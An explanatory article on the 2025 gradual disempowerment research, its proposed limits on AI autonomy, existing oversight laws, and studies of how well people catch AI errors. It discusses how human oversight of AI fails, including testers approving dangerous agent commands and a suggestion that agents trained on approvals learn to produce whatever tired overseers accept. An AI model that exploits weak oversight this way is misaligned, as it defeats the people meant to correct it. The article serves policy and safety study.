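# Limits on AI autonomy and requirements for human participation proposed in 2025 research on gradual disempowerment

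## Gradual disempowerment and the limits its authors proposed

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that occurs as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Until then, discussion of catastrophic risk from AI had mostly concerned deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, and AI systems that abruptly seize power for their own ends. The paper describes a slower process in which AI systems do more or less what their owners ask, firms and governments give them more of the work because doing so is advantageous, and people end up unable to steer the institutions they live under.

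Most of *Gradual Disempowerment* diagnoses the problem. The remedies are brief and come late in the paper, where two bullet points contain its main legal proposals: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some domains, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or participating in markets, and progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, partly to subsidise human participation. The paper does not specify how a legislature would write any of these rules or who would enforce them.

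*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) condensed the argument to eleven pages for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, with a new title and a slightly reworded abstract. The abstract calls for governance aimed at the slow erosion of human influence but names no particular limit. The authors' website labels the January text the full version, which makes it the better source for the exact wording of the proposals. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced the idea to a general audience.

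### Why institutions have served people so far

Despite their failures, markets and governments mostly produce things people want. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems aligned with human preferences and describe two mechanisms that keep them aligned. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting and buying. Implicit alignment comes from the institutions' need for human labour, thought and cooperation.

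The implicit kind needs explaining because, as "Gradual Disempowerment" remarks, nobody has ever seen it absent. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and reasonably content, whether or not it holds elections. A ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to be careful about what to order. A company must offer wages that people will accept, and when workers spend those wages, they influence what other companies make. These incentives protect human interests because anything large requires many people to agree to do it, though nobody designed them as a safeguard.

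Many institutions have behaved monstrously even while they depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues mention seized property, revoked rights and genocide. They argue that even those regimes needed human effort, which gave people some influence over them and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. AI that can do the work would remove that check.

Disempowerment could happen without any failure that people would notice. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario that begins with success: a financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, politicians win elections with AI advisers, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and its share price plummets. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems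 behind a public service well enough to change what those systems do.

The board in that story keeps its legal powers throughout, but using them becomes harder, which shows that replacing people weakens explicit alignment as well as implicit alignment. Ordinary people lose influence in a similar way. Their choices as consumers count in proportion to their income, which for most people comes from wages, and their votes count for more when they can also strike or stop paying tax.

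The paper gives two further reasons why the loss would be hard to reverse. First, many institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. A media company, for example, can use AI to make its output more addictive. Second, the economy, the state and culture affect one another. A state might try to protect human jobs, but the companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. Culture might resist too, but it has also depended on human work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a collection of rough notes on the paper, Davidson (2025) calls it a great point that cultures have so far had to keep their members economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.

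The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may be getting richer. In a hypothetical economy that grows fiftyfold while total human income doubles, people who began with all of the income would end up with 4 per cent of it. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer command the resources they need, and at the extreme they cannot feed themselves. Relative loss can turn into absolute loss because people and machines draw on the same land and energy, and whoever controls the other 96 per cent of income can outbid people for them.

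80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is and lists several reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI may help people handle the problem and that AI systems that are not scheming may never cause a catastrophe on this scale. The claim that seems to need the most support is that institutions will serve people less once they need them less. Rich democracies treat pensioners rather well, even though pensioners do little paid work. This may be because working people still staff and fund those states, and every worker expects to become a pensioner. Nobody has been able to observe whether votes alone would protect a population made up entirely of pensioners, although states that live on oil revenue offer a partial test.

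### Four groups of measures

The paper sorts its responses into four groups. The first is estimating disempowerment, which means developing warning signs and metrics of human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics. The second is preventing excessive AI influence, covered in section 6.3, which contains the two bullets. The third is strengthening human influence through sturdier democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests while remaining competitive with other AI. The fourth is system-wide alignment, a research programme on how to preserve human values in a whole society of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. Most existing work concerns one system and its designer. 80,000 Hours also describes this programme, under the name "ecosystem alignment".

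*Position* does not present these groups as a solution. Its lay summary repeats a sentence from the January version, that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and adds that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. The authors claim even less for the limits in section 6.3, which they regard as a stopgap to allow time for something more lasting.

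### The proposals in section 6.3, one by one

The first bullet joins four separate rules in one sentence. The second describes a tax and two uses for the money. (A third bullet, on cultural norms that favour human agency, concerns attitudes more than law.)

The paper proposes mandatory oversight of critical decisions but gives no test for which decisions are critical. Possible tests include the size of the stakes, irreversibility, and whether the decision moves power away from people, which is closest to the paper's main concern. These tests would select different decisions. Denying a patient a transplant has the gravest stakes for that patient but doesn't change the distribution of power, while a ministry's choice of software supplier harms nobody immediately but may permanently give away a public function. Oversight could also mean anything from a right to read a log afterwards to a duty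 to approve each decision beforehand. In the paper's causal argument, this rule protects explicit alignment by keeping someone in place who can see that an institution has drifted and say no.

A limit on autonomy can go further and forbid a system from taking an action, no matter how many people supervise it. "Domain" could refer to an industry such as banking, a function such as hiring, or a kind of action such as firing a weapon. Autonomy also comes in degrees. A system may draft, recommend, act unless somebody objects, or act alone, and the paper does not specify the degree at which the limit applies. This matters because if only a person may do the job, the institution still needs people who know how to do it, and implicit alignment survives in that domain, but if the person merely has to press a button, the limit is only a weak form of oversight.

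The restriction on owning assets guards against AI systems turning economic power into political power. An AI system that accumulated property could fund lobbying, buy media or hire people, and the spending would not reflect any human owner's wishes. The proposal does not define ownership. To own something in its own name, an AI system would first need legal personhood, the status that lets an entity hold property, make contracts and sue. Under the gradual disempowerment thesis, it is just as worrying if a person holds legal title but an AI system in practice decides what happens to the asset, and a rule against only formal ownership would miss this.

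Taking part in markets is much broader than owning. It could include trading shares, setting prices, bidding for contracts and doing a household's shopping, and software already does some of each. "Restricting" might mean a ban, a cap on volume, or a requirement that a named person be responsible for every order. When people buy things, their spending steers companies toward making what people want. If AI systems came to buy mostly from other AI systems, on no particular person's behalf, demand could grow for decades without reflecting what people want.

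The proposed progressive tax on AI-generated revenue is hard to define. If AI writes a company's software, people sell it and a rented data centre runs it, the company has a single stream of revenue, and the paper offers no method for dividing it. "Progressive" is nearly as unclear as "AI-generated", because rates could rise with the firm's size, its profits, or the share of its work done by machines. The first use of the money is redistribution, which directly protects against absolute disempowerment and preserves consumer choice by keeping money in consumers' hands. Redistribution does little about relative disempowerment unless the tax takes a very large share. The tax is also in tension with the paper's warning that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens.

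The second use of the money is to subsidise human participation in key sectors. The paper does not list the sectors or specify what counts as participation. This is the only item in the two bullets that directly targets what implicit alignment mainly depends on, which is people doing the work.

### Checking the work and doing the work

The gradual disempowerment thesis depends mainly on human participation, which means that people do part of the work themselves. This differs from oversight, in which a person checks an AI system's decisions and can overrule them.

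If a minister gives an outrageous order to a tax office with five thousand staff, they can stall, talk to journalists or walk out, and then the money stops coming in. If AI systems replaced all the staff except twenty inspectors with full authority to overrule any decision, oversight in the narrow sense might well improve, because every decision would leave a record and somebody would have the job of reading it. But the minister could replace the inspectors in a week, and if they walked out, the office would collect as much tax as before. The minister would no longer need the consent of five thousand people, and better inspectors would not restore that need.

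Oversight and participation also need different justifications. People usually defend oversight by saying that the human will catch errors. Collins (2026), who has argued for handing more decisions to AI, points out in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that a large body of research since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) has found statistical prediction to outperform human judgement in some domains. In such a domain, an overseer may make the decisions worse. Participation requires the institution to be unable to do without the human, even if the human is not the better judge. Where the machine is cheaper or more accurate, that means spending more or accepting worse decisions. Collins wants the gains from better decisions, but can also see competition between companies and states driving people out of decision-making altogether.

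A subsidy for participation can also create jobs without bargaining power, a problem the paper's short bullet does not address. If a hospital employs nurses only because the state pays their wages, the nurses depend on the state, and the hospital would be content to lose them. A legal requirement works better, because a hospital that may not open without nurses needs them. But that need lasts only as long as the law, which lasts only as long as voters can make a legislature keep it. The proposals therefore rely on explicit alignment to do what economic necessity used to do unaided, while, according to the paper, explicit alignment is weakening too. This is probably the best reason to treat the measures as temporary, as the word "stopgap" implies.

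Human participation may not preserve human values, either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI, while the values in what the mixed teams produce drift away from those of human-only teams.

### A different remedy for a similar diagnosis

In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series published in April 2025, Drago and Laine start from much the same fear as the disempowerment paper, that companies and states will lose their incentive to care about people once they no longer need them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, reviewed drafts of the series. Its remedies differ considerably from the paper's. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes to avert AI catastrophes by hardening the world against them, diffuse AI to ordinary people,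 and democratise institutions.

Section 6.3 would require or pay institutions to keep people, whereas Drago and Laine mostly propose making people valuable enough that institutions would choose to keep them. They want developers to favour tools that complement human labour over agents that replace it, and to make it easy for a small business to build its local knowledge into its own AI model. They prefer this approach because they distrust central control. They argue that an authority powerful enough to hold back AI everywhere would control both the technology and the economy, and would then no longer need the public. They would have the state tax a person's income but not the activities of that person's AI agents, which avoids having to decide what counts as AI-generated.

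The two works agree on ownership, but Drago and Laine are more definite. They would ban AI systems from owning any asset or share, sitting on a board of directors or holding a top executive post, and they would impose the ban early, before companies have a reason to oppose it. They also concede that human-augmenting technology is not a permanent fix. In April 2025 they expected people's remaining advantages over AI to last at least a few years, and more than a year and a half has passed since then.

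In the longer run, Drago and Laine count on AI that is closely aligned to each user, earns that user an income and acts on the user's judgement. But in a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a co-author of the disempowerment paper wrote that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. For example, every citizen's AI might correctly advise its user to invest in the most automated company available, while the investments together removed the need for the citizens' work. If Drago and Laine are right, limits on AI have to last only until such representatives are good and widespread, whereas the co-author's view implies that people would still need some rule that binds everyone after that.

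## Mandated human oversight: which decisions it covers and what the human must do

A legislature that mandates human oversight of critical decisions has to specify which decisions are covered, when a human reviews them, who that human is, and what information, time and authority they get. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already written such duties for narrower purposes, mostly to protect individuals from unfair treatment.

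The timing of human review determines what the reviewer can still change. Requiring a person to approve each decision beforehand prevents the system from acting alone, but it delays every decision. Having a person watch the system and halt it if necessary causes no delay, but this works only if the system is slow enough to follow. Review afterwards takes the least human time, since people examine only disputed or sampled decisions, but it puts the burden on the person harmed to notice the mistake and object. It can correct some mistakes, such as a wrongly refused welfare benefit that can be paid in arrears, but it comes too late for a patient who needed an operation last month.

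The reviewer could be any employee, a named director, a licensed professional or an outsider. A doctor who can lose a licence answers to somebody besides the insurer that pays the salary, which a call-centre worker usually doesn't. Reviewers also need working conditions that let them disagree. Someone who sees only a score has no way to judge it, and someone with 200 files to clear in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If managers treat every overruling as an error to explain, reviewers will learn to agree. (Whether people catch AI errors even under good conditions is a separate, empirical matter.)

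### Ways to define "critical"

The easiest definition to apply is a list of sectors, such as the one in Annex III of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, counts eight areas in the annex, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The annex also names particular purposes within each area, because a hospital makes trivial decisions as well as grave ones. As reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the entry on essential services covers systems that assess whether natural persons (human beings, not companies) qualify for public benefits or are creditworthy. The entry therefore covers an AI system that refuses a nurse a €5,000 loan, but not one that refuses a company €500 million for a power station. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on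 the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to this restriction.

A second definition covers any decision that seriously affects an individual, whatever the sector. It is more flexible than a list, but somebody has to judge in each case whether the effect is serious enough. It also tends to miss people affected by decisions that aren't about them individually, such as the thousands whose lives change when a factory moves abroad.

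Irreversibility is an appealing criterion because it explains why review must happen before a decision takes effect. But a company can undo almost any decision with enough time and money, so a drafter would need a threshold, for example that undoing it would take more than a year or cost more than half the original outlay. Reversibility also changes over time. A ministry can cancel a software contract fairly easily while it still employs the people who used to do the work, but once they have left, the contract may be permanent in practice.

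A threshold based on money is simpler to check. Merger law already uses such thresholds, requiring companies above certain turnovers to notify the authorities before they combine. But a money threshold misses decisions that involve little money and have large effects, such as a change to how a social network ranks news.

The hardest test for requiring human oversight to write into law is a decision's effect on the distribution of power. "Shifts power away from people" is too vague for a court to apply reliably. A drafter could use narrower signs, such as whether the decision removes a function from elected officials, ends a right of staff or shareholders to block something, or gives an AI system standing authority to spend, hire or punish. Even with these signs, the officials who apply the test may themselves gain power from the decision.

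Existing laws mostly use sector lists and effects on individuals to determine which decisions require human oversight. One reason is probably that someone who is denied a loan knows about it and has a reason to sue, while hardly anyone would sue over a tiny loss of collective influence.

A series of small decisions can fall outside all of these definitions. Suppose a manufacturer's AI system places 25,000 orders a year for parts, averaging €40,000 each and totalling €1 billion. No single order is in a listed sector, concerns an individual, costs much, is hard to cancel or noticeably shifts power. Yet after five years the system has chosen nearly all of the company's suppliers, and the buyers who used to know them have left. EU merger law partly addresses this kind of problem by treating several deals between the same parties within two years as one. That works for a handful of deals between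 known parties, but for 25,000 orders it would be more practical to treat handing purchasing over to the system as the critical decision and require a person to approve it.

### GDPR Article 22 and the credit score that counted as a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

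Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The main rule therefore requires human involvement before the decision, while these exceptions allow it to come afterwards and only on request.

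A company might try to get around the word "solely" by adding a clerk who confirms what the computer proposes, since Article 22 doesn't specify how much the clerk has to do. The 2023 judgment dealt with a closely related problem. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and maintained that lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

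The CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's last step counted, the credit agency would avoid the safeguards, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how the agency produced it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never invokes it.

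This is a useful precedent for any oversight mandate because it depends on what determined the outcome, not on who signed the letter. But the result rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved, as noted on the legal commentary forum Verfassungsblog (2023). It isn't clear what the result would be if banks departed from the score in, say, three cases out of ten. A regulator could easily measure how often clerks agree with the score, but a high rate could mean either that they defer to it or that they check it carefully and find it right.

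Article 22 may soon change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states also resisted, and an April explanatory note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition. However, a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) widens the contract exception so that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Online lenders that could employ loan officers would then find it easier to claim that full automation is "necessary". The right to human intervention would remain, so more of the oversight would happen after the decision instead of before it. White, in *EU member states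 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the Council had agreed on its position and that final negotiations were waiting for the European Parliament.

### AI Act Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act, titled "Human oversight", looks closer to what section 6.3 proposes. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Recital 73*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that,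 where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it can't override.

These are nearly all properties of a product. Article 14 makes it possible for a person to step in, but it requires someone to review a particular decision in only one case: remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate may waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the bodies with the most power over the people they identify.

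According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it when certain risks arise, and assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. On this reading, however, deployers have no clear duty to put the provider's oversight measures into practice, so they could leave even an excellent review screen mostly unused.

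Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the listed powers suit AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an agent has sent a payment or published a confidential file.

Many systems won't have to meet Article 14. AKOS's *High risk AI systems*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that a system in a listed area can avoid the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, unless it profiles individuals. Providers usually classify their own systems, and they have an incentive to describe a tool as merely preparatory, as SCHUFA did with its scores.

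Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. A separate amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the duties for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the date as 2 August 2028. So no one has yet seen the Act's oversight duties in operation, and companies have another year or more to build systems and routines without the oversight they require.

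### Clinicians and insurance denials

Several US states have set a stricter duty for health insurers' decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary. Insurers use software to help make these decisions, and they refuse to pay for treatment judged unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows AI in this process but forbids it to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that judgement. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

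Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas went further in Senate Bill 815 of 2025, which bars an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Read literally, "partly" would also cover a determination by a doctor who gives some weight to the system's conclusion.

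These laws are much more specific than Article 14. They specify the decision (a refusal on medical grounds), the reviewer (a clinician) and when the review must happen (before the refusal takes effect). California sets deadlines for the insurer's decision, which protect patients from delay, but no minimum time for the clinician to spend on a file. State insurance law generally doesn't cover the plans that large employers fund themselves, which federal law governs.

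The California and Arizona duties apply only to refusals, so an AI system can still approve treatment alone. That is sensible if the purpose is to protect patients, because the patient bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal and clinicians can spend their time reviewing those cases. It is less satisfactory if the concern is who controls an institution. An insurer whose software approved nine out of ten requests without a human would have handed over most of its decisions about what care to fund, while complying fully with the law.

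### Graduated approval in the Singapore Consensus

An AI agent may take thousands of actions during one job, and having a person approve each one would defeat the purpose of using it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses this problem. Its companion report on AI agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers choose according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between those points, a person may monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use another AI system to help check them.

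Bengio and colleagues cite a framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. Outlier behaviour depends on the agent's record rather than on how important the decision looks. A payment of €900 might need approval because the agent has never paid that recipient before. Some companies already use similar grades of oversight. OpenAI's agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some risky tasks.

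In the companion report's scheme, developers and users can relax the approval requirements for an agent as it proves reliable. This is a sensible way to catch errors, especially since people who face constant requests for approval tend to stop reading them. But it does nearly the opposite of what a defence against gradual disempowerment requires. Institutions hand over most to the systems that perform best, so human approval would disappear first where replacement had gone furthest. The companion report's controls deal with agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and it leaves risks that spread through society to further research. A statute could still use the four triggers if it also listed some decisions that always require human approval, however good the agent's record.

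### A sample clause for large corporate investments

Large corporate investments decide where people work and what gets built, yet they fall largely outside the laws described above. A clause that borrowed from those laws might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

1. A company with a yearly turnover above €1 billion may not make a covered investment until a responsible person has approved it in writing.
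2. A covered investment is a commitment of more than €50 million to acquire, build, expand or close a business or production site, where the company draws strongly on the output of an AI system in choosing it.
3. Commitments that serve the same purpose and fall within 24 months count as one.
4. The responsible person must be a human director of the company with the power to refuse. The company may not reduce that person's pay or position because of a refusal.
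5. At least ten working days before the approval, the company must give the responsible person the AI system's recommendation, the assumptions that most affect it, and the best alternative that the company rejected.
6. The responsible person must write and sign the reasons for the decision.

The second paragraph applies a money threshold only to things that are hard to undo and adds the CJEU's phrase from the SCHUFA case. The third paragraph adapts the merger rule.

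In a first example, an energy company wants to build a €200 million battery plant. Its AI system reduces 300 possible sites to four and ranks them. The directors argue for two days and choose the site that the system ranked third. The company could plausibly deny that it drew strongly on the system's output, since its directors rejected the site it ranked first. But the system had excluded 296 sites that no director saw, and under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, this screening might also count as a decision.

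The best fix is probably to delete the condition about AI and require a human director to approve every investment above the threshold. Boards of large companies usually approve such investments anyway, so the added burden would be small, and nobody would have to measure how much the AI system contributed. The fifth paragraph would then need to cover the criteria any software used to narrow the options.

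The second case is a retailer whose AI system rents 400 small warehouses over eighteen months at €300,000 each, for a total of €120 million. Renting a warehouse may not count as "acquiring" a site, so the drafter should add the word "lease". The third paragraph then applies, and the total passes €50 million with the 167th lease. A director who refuses at that point leaves the retailer with 166 warehouses, less than half the network, which is a strong reason to approve whatever the merits. Adding up small commitments makes evasion harder, but it can bring the human in too late.

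In the third case, the manufacturer from the earlier example pays €4 million a year for the AI system that places its €1 billion of orders. The clause doesn't apply because the fee is far too small and the orders are for parts, not production sites. Yet this purchase transfers more control to an AI system than the battery plant or the warehouses do.

A seventh paragraph could require the same approval before a company gives any AI system standing authority to commit more than €50 million in a year, and make the approval expire after twelve months. This would cover the manufacturer, and also the retailer before the first lease, because its system was going to commit about €80 million a year.

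Yearly expiry gives the director a choice only while the company has some other way to buy its parts. After three renewals the purchasing staff may have left, and a refusal would stop production. The rule could require the company to give the director a plan for doing the work without the system. To keep that plan credible, the company would have to keep employing some people who know how to buy parts, so an effective oversight rule for this company would have to include a modest participation requirement.

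## Whether human overseers catch AI errors, and how a mandate could be enforced

A rule that requires a director or clinician to review an AI system's decisions assumes that the reviewer will notice when the system is wrong. Reviewers can fail by accepting bad output or by overruling good output.

When lawmakers wrote the earlier oversight rules, they rarely cited evidence on whether human overseers catch AI errors or how a mandate could be enforced. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green objected to the loophole in the word "solely" and argued that officials with real discretion often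 use it badly. Police in London, for example, thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Green concluded that oversight policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

Many of the algorithms in Green's review produced little more than a score. Language models give reasons, which one might expect to make errors easier to spot.

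### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* credits Dratsch and colleagues with the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and less steeply, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, among the most experienced.

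*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That half scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The gap may overstate how far the errors misled physicians, because the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so part of the difference could be the loss of useful help.

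Doubting an AI's quality seems to do little to stop people from following its errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between equally qualified job applicants using simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. The University of Washington (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased system, they followed its bias up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

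Some experiments find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who were paid for speed and had no stake in the task, while all four negative studies used experts doing their own kind of work.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. Over 560 assessments, AI advice led them to change a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so experts must have been misled more than 7 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

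Cardiologists did better still in a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the AI model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of these, and the combination made fewer errors overall.

Oversight therefore works best when specialists review work they could have done themselves. This is a problem for a long-term mandate, since such specialists tend to leave once AI does the job.

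### People supervising agents

An agent may take dozens of steps and then return work that looks fine. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers build small functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent. People with more experience of agents did no better than others.

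Better displays of an agent's work have given overseers only limited help in catching errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that browses the web. In the second study, participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The third study tested an interface built around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few participants, the studies could detect only large effects, but the results do not support the idea that an agent's log is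 enough to make someone a competent overseer.

By far the largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies its decision to let an AI classifier, instead of the user, approve most of its coding agent's actions. It describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands that the agent asked to run. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

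The testers worked in a test environment where a wrong click could not destroy anything of their own, so developers working on real projects might do better. But real users of the product approve 97 per cent of such requests. They reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that people review more carefully when they face a few substantial decisions. However, a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

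### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a more basic problem than tiredness. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who only approves an agent's work stops practising the skills needed to judge it. A programmer who no longer writes code gradually loses touch with how the program works and finds each new change harder to evaluate. This extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation takes away routine practice and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases.

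Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may unintentionally make this worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals as a sign of good work, the agents will learn to produce whatever a tired person approves, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for tiredness. Medical Economics mentions endoscopists whose proficiency declined after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Anthropic's falling refusal rate, however, shows only that people tire within a session, which a break might fix. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it's plausible that people oversee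 better once they learn what they missed. In ordinary work they seldom find out, because an error they miss may never be discovered.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, enforced breaks, and regular spells of doing the work without AI, all of which a legislature could require.

### When overruling the machine makes things worse

An alert and independent reviewer may still do harm. According to Green, judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better and overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

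Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring AI advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, so the physicians who had access to it evidently failed to use much of what it could offer. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

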